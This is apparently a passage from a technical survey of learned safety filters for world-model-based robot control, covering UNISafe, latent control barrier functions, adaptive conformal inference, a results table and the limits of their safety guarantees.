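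Kang and colleagues use $G$ as a constraint inside MPC. The planner considers only plans that keep $G$ below the limit at every step, so there is nothing to override afterwards. In tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, loose limits led to low rewards and frequent falls, which they attribute to the planner exploiting errors in the model.

A filter that checks only data density can treat crash states as safe if the recordings contain many crashes. UNISafe avoids this problem with its failure classifier, and *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by training only on safe demonstrations.

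Their filter adapts control barrier functions from control theory. A barrier function $B$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. Suppose the limit is $2B$ per second. Then $B$ may fall at a rate of up to 1 per second when $B=0.5$, but only 0.2 per second when $B=0.1$, and it may not fall at all at the boundary, where $B=0$. Among the actions that respect this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action, so it corrects the robot gradually instead of switching to a different policy.

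Training $B$ also needs unsafe examples. Castañeda and colleagues create them by picking actions that a demonstrator would be unlikely to take, predicting one step ahead with a learned latent model, and labeling the predicted states unsafe. This method mislabels a familiar state as unsafe if the model predicts that state after an impossible action.

They tested the filter in two simulations with camera images. A round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle, and a car commanded only to drive straight had to follow a corridor with corners. The table shows the share of time in collision (in the room, this includes time outside its limits) and how strongly each filter changed the actions. The results for the last two filters are from the threshold that gave the fewest collisions.

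| Filter | Room, collision | Room, change | Car, collision | Car, change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Density of the action | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble variance | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function had the fewest collisions and changed the actions far less than the density filter did. This result fits the corridor argument, because both of the simpler filters look only at the next action. However, they also passed the original action through unchanged if none of 200 sampled actions met the threshold, which probably accounts for some of their collisions. The members of the ensemble may also have made the same wrong predictions, since no recording showed a collision.

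In block plucking, Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, failed in 20% of the tests. A version trained only on successful attempts failed in 28%, but it had half as much training data, which may explain part of the difference.

Later work has applied barrier functions to real robots. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares gradual correction with an on/off filter on a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The paper counts stalls separately from spills, so a filter can't score well just by keeping the arm still.

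### A floor that became slippery

UNISafe compares each step with the training data, so it can't detect changes in the world after that data was collected. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's divergence stayed low because its members had all learned the old speed. In their example, UNISafe reacted too late and the car hit an obstacle.

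Their own filter measures the distance between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value it finds inside. When the predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

The radius follows a method called adaptive conformal inference. The filter aims for a share $\alpha$ of errors outside the ball, and after each step it updates its working level $\alpha_t$:

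$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if not. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next ball covers 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%. A hit raises it by only 0.005. A cap from calibration recordings keeps the ball from growing into meaningless latent states, and the filter starts at this cap because it has no errors to go on yet.

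Cao and Bansal report fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on hardware. They also prove a limit on the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius. The limit is loose for short tasks. With the numbers above, 100 steps and a calibration allowance of 5%, it is 34%. It also does not directly bound collisions. The filter can detect a wrong prediction only after the robot has acted, so if the first wrong prediction in the corridor came in the second state, the filter would detect it too late.

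*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also combines this method with learned safety values. Cao and Bansal criticise ACoFi, a filter that compares the safety value with the target it was trained to match, because the two can agree perfectly even when the model is wrong.

UNISafe has another gap when outcomes are truly random, because it averages over them. If a push leads to a margin of 0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.4 otherwise, the average is 0.41, so the push looks safe. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* instead plans for the worst plausible outcome. During training, an adversary changes the model's predictions to make the outcome as bad as possible within a calibrated set of plausible outcomes. Without this restriction, the adversary could produce impossible accidents, and the robot would hardly move.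 On a real Franka arm, the method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

### What the guarantee covers

Seo and colleagues say that UNISafe doesn't guarantee safety. Their statistical guarantee covers only the detector's false alarms, not the safety value or the fallback policy.

Both of these networks learn from the world model's predictions, and bootstrapping can spread an error in the safety value to earlier states. Suppose the detector flags the fourth state of the corridor, but the network estimates the second state's safety value at +0.3 instead of −0.2. The filter then lets the robot in, even though the detector made no error.

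UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. The filter cannot save a robot that starts in the second state of the corridor. If the robot starts in an unfamiliar scene, the fallback policy may act randomly, so the filter has the rule for stopping.

The encoder also limits the filter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. If the encoder gives a loose block and a jammed one the same latent state, the filter must either allow the same pull on both or prevent it on both. Better calibration can't change this, but adding safety labels to the encoder's training might.

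It is also unclear how well UNISafe would work with a planner. In its manipulation tests, the proposed actions came from policy networks, a person or recordings, none of which search the world model for low-cost actions at run time. A planner that doesn't account for the filter may propose the same blocked action after every override and never finish the task. Using the safety value as a constraint during planning, as Kang and colleagues do with density, would avoid this. But the planner would then tend to pick plans whose safety the network overestimates, just as it picks plans whose cost the model underestimates.
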